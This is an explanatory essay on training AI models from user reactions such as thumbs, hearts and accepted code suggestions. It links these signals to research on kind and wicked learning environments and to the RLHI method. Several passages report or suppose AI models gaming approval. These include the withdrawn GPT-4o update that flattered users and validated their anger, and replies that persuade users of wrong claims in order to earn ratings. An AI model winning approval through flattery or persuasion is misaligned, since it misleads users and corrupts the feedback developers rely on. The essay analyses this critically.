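# User feedback as a wicked learning environment for training AI systems

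## How the reactions of users become training data

User feedback is any reaction from the people using a released AI model that reaches the developer and can shape a later version. Examples include a thumbs-up, a complaint typed in the next message, and a programmer's acceptance of a code suggestion. Several developers now train on such reactions. Meta trained versions of its assistant to earn more heart emojis, as Han, Chen and colleagues describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its suggestion model throughout the day based on which suggestions programmers accept and reject, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

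A model trained to do more of what users react well to may learn to do better work, but it may also learn whatever else draws a good reaction, such as a cheerful tone. Much depends on how closely the reactions track the quality of the work. Psychologists who study expertise call a learning environment kind when its feedback matches the situation where the lesson will apply, and wicked when the two differ systematically, so that experience can teach the wrong lesson.

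### Post-training, step by step

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of writing. That makes it good at continuing a web page, which is different from following an instruction. Post-training is the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that later work starts from. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

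The process begins with example replies. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test. Such workers, called annotators, are paid to write or judge model replies under written guidelines. The contractors wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate those replies.

Next, paid annotators ranked four to nine replies from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

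The pairs then train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number. Its job is to predict how people would rate the reply. For a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, training lowers this quantity:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, named after two statisticians who published a method for analysing paired comparisons in 1952. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first reply. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred reply scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Training raises the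 preferred reply's score and lowers the other's, with the largest changes where the current scores get the order wrong.

The formula uses only the differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt does not change the loss. Raw scores are therefore a poor guide to which prompts a model handles badly. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *CharacterFlywheel*, while improving the chat characters on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. When they selected the prompts with the lowest average scores for extra training, role-play and romantic conversations appeared four times too often, because longer conversations received lower scores overall.

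The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT this way on 31,000 customer prompts, with no further human labels. They also subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting from the model that had learned from the example replies. The penalty guards against overoptimization, in which training raises a proxy score so far that what it is meant to measure gets worse.

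A reward signal is a score that training pushes the model to raise, and a modern assistant usually has several. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that it defines these signals by considering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written specification of good behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weights of the signals shape the resulting model.

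### What changes when users do the judging

OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts used to train InstructGPT, but annotators made all the judgments. Replacing those judgments with users' reactions changes the data in several ways.

The most obvious advantage of user reactions is that they are free, and users produce a great many of them while doing something else. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* that most of a chatbot's conversations happen after its training has ended, which leaves a lot of potential training data unused. Cursor's suggestion model handles over 400 million requests a day, whereas the InstructGPT comparisons covered 33,000 prompts in total. But only a small fraction of user traffic includes a stated opinion. About 0.1% of the messages from Meta's assistant receive a heart, which was still enough for Han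 and colleagues to assemble a training set with 100,000 hearts.

Users also usually rate one reply, while annotators compare several. *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, a 2026 paper, describes an assistant that drafts several replies, predicts how the user would respond to each and then shows one. The user responds only to that draft, so a simulated user has to supply the missing responses. The Bradley-Terry loss also needs a pair of replies, so both Meta teams instead trained a classifier on their user data as the reward model. It estimates the probability $p$ that a reply will draw a given reaction, and its loss is $-\log p$ when the reaction came and $-\log(1-p)$ when it did not. The classifier learns from replies to different prompts by different people, such as a birthday poem that received a heart and a tax answer that received no reaction. The loss does not separate the quality of the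 reply from the nature of the request.

Users have no guidelines on what to reward. A user who presses a thumbs-up may mean that the answer was right, that it was funny, or simply thanks. Meta's annotators for the chat characters, by contrast, rank replies by how engaging they are and answer set questions, such as whether a reply refused a harmless request or reused a stock phrase. InstructGPT's annotators, after screening, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Han and colleagues consider the lack of guidelines an advantage of user feedback, because guidelines carry the preferences of the researchers who wrote them. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *WildFeedback* that annotators' preferences often differ from those of real users.

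An annotator often reads a conversation that someone else had, whereas a user rates replies to her own messages, so she knows what she wanted and may have to live with the answer. The reply can also change her mood or beliefs before she rates it. Users also have their own motives. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, note that people who use a chatbot by choice may care more about it than paid workers do, yet not enough to bother with useful feedback. Their classifier labeled roughly 30% of the people who talked to Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot 3 as goading it or sending it toxic messages.

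### The channels

A feedback channel is one way in which a user's reaction reaches the developer. Some channels carry explicit feedback, a judgment the user states. Others carry implicit feedback, a judgment the developer infers from what the user does or says next. (Usage varies: Han and colleagues call a heart implicit, although the user presses it to express an opinion.) These are the main ones:

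- Thumbs and other reaction buttons. A ChatGPT user presses thumbs-down under a bad answer. BlenderBot 3 followed a thumbs-down with a menu of reasons, such as "off topic" or "nonsensical".
- Side-by-side choices. An assistant shows two replies to one question and the user picks the better. Here a user produces the same kind of pair that annotators do.
- Follow-up messages. "Thank you" suggests a satisfied user, "revise it" a dissatisfied one. Shi and colleagues found such signals in about 12.8% of some 149,000 multi-turn conversations with ChatGPT, and dissatisfaction turned up in more than twice as many conversations as satisfaction.
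- Regenerating. The user asks for another attempt at the same reply.
- Copying or editing. Someone pastes a drafted letter into an email and rewrites half of it first. Cursor tracks whether its coding agent's edits are still in the code later on.
- Continuing or leaving. Meta's character team recorded whether a user wrote again within ten minutes. Over a longer span, a developer can record whether a new user is still active in the second week.
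- Accepting code. A programmer presses the Tab key to take a suggestion, or types past it.
- Buying or returning goods. A shopper buys the tent that an assistant recommended, and sends it back after one wet weekend.

Somebody has to write a rule that turns users' behaviour into training data. In *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the software project RLinf gives a simple rule for code suggestions that counts pressing Tab as acceptance, and any other edit or ten seconds without Tab as rejection. A programmer who reads carefully for eleven seconds before deciding is therefore recorded as rejecting the suggestion. Follow-up messages need more processing. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 sort messages using 18 criteria and then summarise what the user seemed to want. The reply that drew the complaint became the rejected half of a pair. GPT-4 then wrote a new reply with the summary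 as its instructions, and this became the preferred half, although the user never saw it.

### Reward, filter, measurement

Developers put these signals to three quite different uses, and arguments about user feedback often run them together.

One way to train on user reactions is to use them directly as the reward. Cursor's code suggestions are the clearest case, because no reward model comes between the reaction and the training. Jackson and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified scheme in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns -0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$ on average, so the model does best by showing a suggestion only when acceptance is more than 25% likely. Each round of training needs reactions to the current version, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release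 a version and gather them. Meta's experiment with heart reactions used a reward model instead. Han and colleagues trained a classifier to predict hearts and gave its score a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, both based on annotators' judgments. Training then ran for around 10,000 steps.

A signal can also filter training examples. For the chat characters, Meta's models generate several candidate replies to a real user's message, reward models score them, and the best one becomes a training example if it clears a threshold. Nie and colleagues let predictions of two user reactions, a thumbs-up and a continued conversation, contribute to that ranking. The chat model then learns to imitate the selected replies, which existing models wrote. It doesn't search for new ways to raise the score, as it would in reinforcement learning.

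A developer can also use reactions only to measure a model. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get different versions of a product, and the developer compares how the groups behave. Meta's character team typically gave 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the old one, then compared the results over a week. It measured how regularly people used the characters and, among those who used them at all, how much. Cursor has tested its coding agent in the same way. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that edits from the improved version survived in the code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Measurement alone doesn't change the model, but it informs the decision to release. A company that releases only the versions that win its tests is therefore still selecting for whatever the tests measure, though much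 more slowly than training would.

One signal can be used in more than one of these ways. Meta used its heart predictor as a reward and also to forecast how well candidate models would do with users before any user had tried them.

### From Jabberwacky to thumbs

Chatbots were learning from users before modern assistants existed. The British programmer Rollo Carpenter put Jabberwacky online in 1997 and its successor, Cleverbot, in 2008. Cleverbot searches its saved conversations for a match to the incoming message and replies with what a person once said in response. Users supply these sentences without anyone having to judge them. Microsoft's Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, also used people's responses to refine its conversation, as Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* recounts. Trolls targeted it, Tay began posting offensive messages, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours.

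Later systems tried to separate good training examples from bad ones. A chatbot built by Hancock and colleagues in 2019 estimated how satisfied its partner was. When the estimate was high, it saved the partner's next message as an example to imitate, which works for small talk because both sides are doing the same thing. When the estimate was low, it asked, "What should I have said instead?" The extra examples improved its conversation, though its partners were paid crowdworkers told to chat naturally.

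Meta released BlenderBot 3 to the public in 2022 to learn from its users. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3* that paid data collection does not scale and may miss what real users care about, and proposed learning from the people who chose to use the system instead. The release yielded over 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. Xu and colleagues trained a successor on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings combined with crowdworkers' judgments. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the successor's replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

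In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signal for GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger.

There are roughly three views on how developers should use these reactions. The first is that a model should learn directly from its users, because their reactions are closer to what matters than any annotator's guess. The second is that developers should keep users' approval out of the reward, because a model rewarded for approval will learn to win it, by flattery or concealment where those work. The third, which is close to what Nie and colleagues settled on in practice, is that developers should use the reactions to choose training examples and check releases, but base the reward on more carefully controlled judgments.

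## When experience teaches the right lesson: findings from expertise research

The three views disagree partly because they assume different things about how well a user's reaction reflects the quality of the work. Psychologists studying a similar problem in people have found that some professionals get better with practice while others only get more confident, often because of differences in the feedback they receive.

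The physician and writer Lewis Thomas told a story about a doctor in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was known for recognising typhoid fever at its earliest stage. The doctor believed he could detect the disease by the look and feel of the tongue, so he felt patients' tongues and then announced who was about to fall ill. His predictions were always right, because he did not wash his hands and was infecting the patients himself. Thomas called him "a more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary", the cook who infected dozens of New Yorkers without having symptoms herself.

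This doctor seemed to have excellent conditions for learning. He saw many patients, made definite predictions and soon found out what happened. Because every result supported his theory, he had little reason to try washing his hands or leaving some patients' tongues untouched, though either could have revealed his mistake.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the story in 2001 to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, as Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer recall in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (2015). Hogarth originally defined it as one in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate, plentiful and connects outcomes to the actions or judgments that led to them.

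### Learning setting and target setting

Poor, misleading and missing feedback are different problems, but Hogarth and colleagues (2015) explain them all by separating two settings. A person picks up information in the learning setting (L) and uses it to predict or choose in the target setting (T). For example, a personnel manager learns from past applicants how well a test predicts performance (L), then uses the test on new applicants (T). Her environment is kind if L and T match apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. Hogarth and colleagues distinguish six cases and illustrate each with hiring.

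| Case | How L and T compare | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| A (kind) | They match exactly. | Test scores predict performance perfectly. |
| B (kind) | They match apart from random error. | Scores predict performance imperfectly, so some high scorers disappoint. |
| C (wicked) | L lacks part of T. | The manager never hires anyone who scores below 10, so she has no record of how low scorers perform. |
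| D (wicked) | T is only a part of L. | The local university lowers its admission standards and the best-qualified graduates disappear from the applicant pool, but the manager does not know. |
| E (wicked) | L and T overlap only in part, for systematic reasons. | People who pass the test get excellent mentors, who improve their performance. |
| F (wicked) | L and T have nothing in common. | The manager judges candidates by their looks, which have no bearing on performance. |

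It may seem odd to call B kind, since a noisy test can be very frustrating to use. With enough noise, a manager in case B may even predict worse than one in case C. The difference is in what more experience does for her. Suppose that each performance review has a systematic error $b$ and a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $n$ independent reviews then has an expected squared error of

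$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Collecting more reviews reduces the random error but not the bias. If mentors add 5 points to everyone's performance and the random error is 10 points, a single review has an expected squared error of 25 + 100 = 125. Averaging a hundred reviews reduces that to 26. Averaging a million reduces it to just over 25, and the manager's estimate is still about 5 points too high.

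This is why larger samples do not fix the problem in cases C to F, at least when the new observations come from the same source as the old ones. A manager in case C could learn nothing about low scorers from ten thousand more high scorers, but could learn a great deal from ten low scorers.

Change over time can also create mismatches. A shopkeeper whose sales rise every December can learn the pattern from a few years' records, and her environment is kind because those records contain the information she needs about the future. The manager in case D has no records that would help predict what the university was going to do.

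People rarely check whether the setting where they learned something matches the setting where they apply it. Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, attribute many errors of inference to an unspoken assumption that the two match. Even a person who suspects that something is missing from her experience may not be able to correct for it, because the right correction depends on what the missing cases would have shown.

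### How a useless test gets a good record

Several of these mismatches can occur together and make a bad judgment look good. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, summarise their 1978 argument about why people stay confident in judgments of little or no value. For example, an employer who acts on her judgments sees how the people she hired turn out, but not the people she rejected. The success rate she observes also depends on how many applicants could do the job, what share of applicants she hires and what the firm does for new staff.

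Suppose that 100 people apply for a job and 60 of them could do it. The manager gives them a test, but the scores have no connection to ability. She hires the top 20 scorers, and about 12 of them are able to do the job. The firm then mentors all 20, which brings 4 of the other 8 up to standard. At the end of the year the manager counts 16 successes out of 20 and credits the test. She never learns that 48 of the 80 people she turned away could have done the job.

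A test is informative to the extent that high scorers are more likely than low scorers to be able:

$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{high score}) - P(\text{able} \mid \text{low score}) = 0.60 - 0.60 = 0$$

The manager's 80% success rate is the 60% she would have got from any random group of applicants plus the 20 points that the mentors added, so it estimates neither of the probabilities above. If the firm hires 2,000 people in the same way, about 1,600 will succeed, and she will become even more confident in the test.

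She could find out the truth by hiring some low scorers and assigning mentors by lot. If the test is useless and mentors help everyone equally, about 80% of the mentored employees and about 60% of the others would succeed, whatever their scores. But she would have to hire people she expects to fail. Einhorn and Hogarth describe the same dilemma for a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. They tip well, which seems to prove him right. To test his judgment, he would have to give poor service to some customers he expects to be generous, and he would lose money if his judgment was sound.

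Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model that combined the quality of a judgment with these other influences on outcomes. They found that people could become and remain overconfident in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions, but the model does not establish how common this is among real employers.

### The hot stove effect

The manager's mistakes about rejected applicants persist because she has no further contact with them. Something similar happens to anyone who tries an option, dislikes the result and moves on. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

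Experience corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. A diner who has a lucky first meal at a mediocre restaurant goes back and finds out that it is mediocre, but one who has an unlucky first meal at a good restaurant stays away and keeps her low opinion. Online reviews can have the same problem, as Denrell notes in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024). If a product's early reviews are poor, fewer people buy it and write the later reviews that might correct them.

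The learner doesn't have to avoid the option altogether. In one of Denrell's examples, an option's payoffs vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice. If the average so far is positive, she tries it ten more times, and if it is negative, only once more. She then takes the plain average of all her results.

Suppose her first two results average +1, so they add up to 2. The next ten add nothing on average, so her expected final estimate is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two results average −1, they add up to −2. One more result adds nothing on average, so her expected final estimate is −2/3, or about −0.67. Later results dilute bad luck at the start much less than good luck. Across all possible starts, the final estimate averages −0.141, and 58.7% of the estimates are negative. The bias grows when the payoffs vary more. With a standard deviation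 of 5, the average estimate is −0.705.

This learner correctly calculated an ordinary average, which would have been unbiased if she had fixed the number of trials in advance. Denrell also considers learners who weigh the evidence perfectly by the rules of probability. Their beliefs are right on average across all learners, but in his model most still underestimate, while a minority overestimate by a larger amount.

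Larger samples help here, unlike in the case of the mentors, because the bias disappears as a learner collects more observations of the option. But a discouraged learner has little reason to collect them. Denrell and March found that the bias works against risky and new options in particular, and that it weakens when learning is slower or less precise. A slow learner, however, also spends longer on options that really are bad.

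### When to trust an expert

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment. Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions within moments. The two psychologists expected to disagree when they compared their views in a 2009 article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, but found that they mostly agreed. The article gives two conditions that must hold before anyone can develop skilled intuition.

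Experience teaches the right lesson when two conditions hold. First, the environment must have high validity, meaning that its cues have a stable relationship to outcomes. Second, people need enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns show what people can learn under these conditions. Some of them could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular infants and identified the cues they were using. Some of these cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

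An environment can have high validity even when outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but better bets still pay off more often. By contrast, experts who made long-term political forecasts for the psychologist Philip Tetlock did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to forecast, so practice would not help.

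That failure differs from that of the typhoid doctor, who saw a reliable pattern but misunderstood its cause. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise treat the predictability of a task and the quality of its feedback as separate limits on expertise. A person who guesses coin flips gets immediate, perfect feedback but never improves. An emergency-room doctor has real diagnostic signs to work with but sees only the immediate result of a treatment, and the patients who come back are a biased sample of those she treated. Weather forecasters have reliable cues, such as pressure and wind, and also learn within a day whether it rained. When the forecasters in one study gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time.

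Most people are not so well calibrated. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who say they are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence often reflects how consistent the available information is, whatever its quality. Kahneman experienced this as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After each interview, he felt he knew the candidate and could predict how the candidate would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but his feeling of insight in each new case stayed as strong as before.

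Kahneman and Klein recommend assessing the environment and the judge's history of learning in it, rather than relying on confidence. They draw on a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who sorted professions by whether experienced people performed well. He found evidence of expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Many people in the second group must predict human behaviour, and some, such as hiring managers, seldom find out what became of the people they turned down.

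Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning that people have real skill in some tasks of their profession and none in others. They believe this is normal among professionals. An auditor may be good at checking the money customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge a company's commercial prospects well without being able to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

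Fractionated expertise encourages overconfidence because an expert's success in one task leads both her and observers to trust her judgment in others. Kahneman was especially interested in professionals such as psychotherapists, who get plenty of feedback on short-term matters, but whose feedback on long-term judgments is late, sparse and hard to interpret.

### Messy work can have good feedback

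Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* argues that messy subjects such as business can still be kind learning environments. In an ill-structured domain, the same concept takes very different forms from case to case. One of Commoncog's examples is estimating how long a new software feature will take to build. Every feature is different, and the answer depends on the state of the existing code, the difficulty of the problem and what the team knows. Still, an engineer who writes down each estimate can compare it with the finishing date, so her feedback on this particular judgment is fairly good.

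Feedback can also be bad in a field with dependable rules. Medicine has many valid cues, yet Hogarth considered the emergency room a classic wicked environment. Patients with minor problems go home to their own doctors and patients with serious ones move to another ward, so the emergency staff rarely learn how the treatment turned out. A hospital could improve this feedback by sending the staff the later results. Investors can improve their own feedback by keeping a journal of their decisions and the reasons for them, which stops them from remembering a lucky guess as a sound analysis.

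Whether a subject's feedback is wicked depends largely on who observes the outcome, when they observe it, and whether the result reaches the person who made the judgment, as well as on the structure of the subject itself. People can sometimes change these arrangements, and Hogarth and colleagues recommend deliberately building kind environments. In earlier experiments, Hogarth and Soyer let people watch a random process play out many times in a simulation. The participants then judged probabilities quite accurately in problems that people usually get wrong.

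### Two learners in AI training

These psychologists studied people, so applying their findings to language models takes some care. The model and its developer can both learn the wrong lesson from the same user reactions. The model changes in response to the reward signal, and the developer reads the metrics and decides what to train and release.

For the model, L consists of the replies it produced in training and the scores they received, while T is its later work for users. If flattering replies score well, training makes flattery more likely. The model has learned what its feedback rewarded. That lesson is wrong only relative to the developer's goal, which was presumably to help people, and someone has to notice the mismatch.

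A developer may be in the same position as the hiring manager. If a company releases a new model together with a redesigned app and an advertising campaign, use may go up because of the redesign and the campaign, which, like the mentors, would have improved the results whichever model was chosen. An A/B test deals with this problem by assigning users to models at random. Both groups can have the same app and the same advertising, so a difference in use must come from the model or from chance. Companies with millions of users can run such tests with far less risk than the waiter, who would have to treat his best customers badly.

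An A/B test can show that a new version caused more people to press thumbs-up, but not whether the answers they received were better. The risk of confusing the two is greatest when a company trains a model on a reaction and then judges the result by the same reaction, as Meta did with predicted hearts. If people give hearts for something other than good work, a model that learns to produce it will still pass a check based on hearts.

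People forget, get tired and apply their own rules inconsistently, but these problems matter much less for AI. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgments with mechanical predictions. The mechanical predictions were more accurate in 63 studies, the clinicians in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65. Kahneman and Klein say statistical methods did better because they pick up weak cues and use them consistently. Training a neural network has much the same advantage.

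Practice is also less scarce for AI systems. A chess master may need 10,000 hours of practice, and an emergency-room doctor may see a rare disease once in several years. Cursor's suggestion model, by contrast, has plenty of cases. Averaging 100,000 independent reactions makes the random error about 316 times smaller than in a single reaction. Case B, which limits so many human experts, is therefore a modest problem for a developer with a popular product.

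Systematic mismatch between feedback and quality affects AI systems as fully as it affects people. It can be worse for a learner that is good at finding weak cues, because that learner will also find the ones that lead to approval without better work. Kahneman and Klein generally expect people with enough experience and rapid feedback to discover simple, valid cues, except in wicked environments. They also report that a useful algorithm needs a reliable, measurable criterion and conditions that are unlikely to change. User reactions are easy to measure, but the three views disagree about how reliable they are as a criterion.

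The four wicked cases have fairly direct counterparts in user feedback:

- In case C, most replies draw no stated reaction, and the users who do respond may differ from those who stay silent.
- In case D, a developer trains on reactions from a time when people brought both easy and hard questions, without realising that the remaining users bring only the hard ones.
- In case E, a reply changes the person who judges it, as when a confident but wrong explanation persuades a user and she rewards it with a thumbs-up.
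- In case F, the reaction has nothing to do with the quality of the work, as when a cheerful closing line draws hearts whether or not the answer above it is correct.

Case E most closely resembles the typhoid story. The doctor's examination caused the illness that confirmed his diagnosis. Similarly, a persuasive reply can convince a user that its claims are true, and the user then approves of the reply because they believe those claims.

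The hot stove effect may also affect both learners, the model and its developers. Suppose that programmers would accept a certain kind of code suggestion 35% of the time, above the 25% at which it is worth showing in Cursor's simplified scheme. There is still an 18% chance that they would reject the first four ($0.65^4 \approx 0.18$). If the model then stopped showing suggestions of that kind, it would get no further reactions to correct the mistake. If a kind of suggestion was instead accepted unusually often at first, the model would keep showing it, and its acceptance rate would soon fall to its true level. Training can reduce this problem by keeping some randomness in what the model shows, though users would then see a few more unwelcome suggestions. Developers face a similar choice when a new version loses a one-week test. They can drop it, or they can test it on users for longer to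 find out whether it was unlucky.

Fractionated expertise suggests that feedback from a single channel will vary in quality from task to task. Someone who asks an assistant for a joke knows at once whether it made her laugh, and her reaction is very nearly the outcome. If she asks how to declare income from a rented room, she may rate the answer just as quickly, although the tax office won't respond for months. A model trained on both ratings could get better at jokes while learning only to sound convincing about tax. The average approval rate would rise without showing a developer this difference.

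## The case for training models on user feedback

Researchers who want models to learn from their users generally accept that user feedback is noisy. But they think the usual alternative, annotation, has a deeper problem, because annotators have to guess what someone else needs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) argues that annotators bring their own opinions and rules of thumb to an artificial situation, where they see a request without the history behind it. A finished dataset also doesn't reflect later changes in what people want.

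In Hogarth's terms, this is a claim that annotation is the wicked environment, because the model learns from paid workers who judge isolated requests (L) but then serves people with their own goals (T).

### The argument from experience

Jin and colleagues present their work as part of a larger programme. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning, argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems. It started from about a hundred thousand human-written proofs, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system, which can check every step.

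Most assistants learn instead from what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement. For example, an expert judges a proposed cake recipe without anyone baking the cake. A model trained this way has trouble discovering recipes that are better than the expert realises, because the expert will give them low scores. Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. For example, people can report whether the cake they ate was tasty or whether their headache went away after they took a medicine.

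This argument supports user feedback only when the user is reacting to a consequence. A person who presses thumbs-up after only reading the recipe is prejudging it, just as the expert did, and probably knows less about baking. Silver and Sutton do not dwell on this difference, and they list likes alongside exam results and error rates as possible grounded signals.

Silver and Sutton also give users' satisfaction a fairly limited role. If a user asks for help getting fit, a neural network could combine her heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward, and adjust the combination according to how satisfied she says she is. A small amount of human feedback would guide a large amount of learning from measurements, and people could correct a badly chosen reward before it did much harm, though they say nothing guarantees this.

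A chatbot has the user's next message but usually no heart-rate data, so practical research has concentrated on getting as much information as possible from that message.

### Turning a complaint into a training pair

Much of this research uses WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT from people who got free access in exchange for their logs. In 2024, Shi and colleagues used it to build 20,281 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and compared training on these pairs with training on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset in which GPT-4 judges the replies. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses another model to compare replies to 805 questions with a reference model's replies, and corrects for length. Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, won 24.3% of the comparisons before training, 32.5% after training on UltraFeedback and 34.9% after training on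 the pairs built from users' complaints. But when GPT-4 wrote the replies for both datasets, Qwen 2 did slightly better after training on UltraFeedback, at 40.6% against 39.4%.

Jin and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). They first had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat. About 27% of messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 27% repeated an earlier request with feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint, and 5% repeated one without feedback. Only 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages were repeated requests with feedback, so users in long conversations are mostly still trying to get what they asked for.

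Suppose that a user asks why sleep matters, gets a vague answer and writes, "Can you add some numbers?" RLHI turns this into training data in four steps:

1. A classifier recognises the message as a renewed attempt with feedback.
2. The model rewrites its answer with the message in view, and adds some figures.
3. A reward model scores both versions. If the rewrite scores lower than the original, RLHI discards it, and a further filter removes pairs of poor overall quality.
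4. The rewrite becomes the preferred reply and the original becomes the rejected one.

Jin and colleagues did the rewriting with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same small model they went on to train, so it was not copying a stronger model. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, they also had Llama replace ChatGPT's side of the conversations. The rejected reply is therefore a reconstruction that the user never saw.

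Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without training a separate reward model. For a conversation $x$, a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, it lowers

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x, p)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x, p)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x, p)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x, p)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of a reply under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the model responds to the pairs. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, but with each reply scored by how much more likely training has made it. At the start, the ratios are all 1 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model has made the rewrite four times as likely and the original a quarter as likely, the loss falls to 0.56.

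The remaining symbol, $p$, is a profile of the user. In RLHI, a model reads each user's past conversations and summarises what that person tends to like. According to these profiles, 50% of 5,000 WildChat users preferred long, informative answers and 36% preferred short ones. A model trained on their average preference would give many of them answers of the wrong length.

The profile also lets RLHI learn from requests that drew no reaction. The model writes 64 replies to a request, and a reward model given the user's profile scores each one. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies become a training pair. Jin and colleagues call this version "user-based rewards" and the version that starts from complaints "user-guided rewrites".

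To test both versions of RLHI, they held out the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model judged whether that user would prefer each new reply or ChatGPT's original. Each version had a baseline with the user information taken out.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Preferred to ChatGPT's reply (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
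| Rewrites made without seeing the complaint | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| User-guided rewrites | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Rewards that ignore the user's profile | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| User-based rewards | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Most of the gains also appeared in the baselines. User-guided rewrites raised the first figure by 19.5 points and rewriting without the complaint raised it by 13.8, so the complaint added 5.7. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, the user information made almost no difference, but this matters less because those tests involve no particular user whose tastes a model could learn. Ten human judges preferred both versions of RLHI to the untrained model, in 73% and 74% of comparisons, though this does not isolate the value of the feedback.

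Filtering mattered even more. User-guided rewrites gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with filtering, but only 2.5 without it. The filter used Athene-RM-8B, a conventional reward model trained on preference pairs. So RLHI still relies on outside judgment, because users' complaints guide the rewrites but a model trained on other comparisons is used to choose which ones to keep.

### A reward model built from follow-up messages

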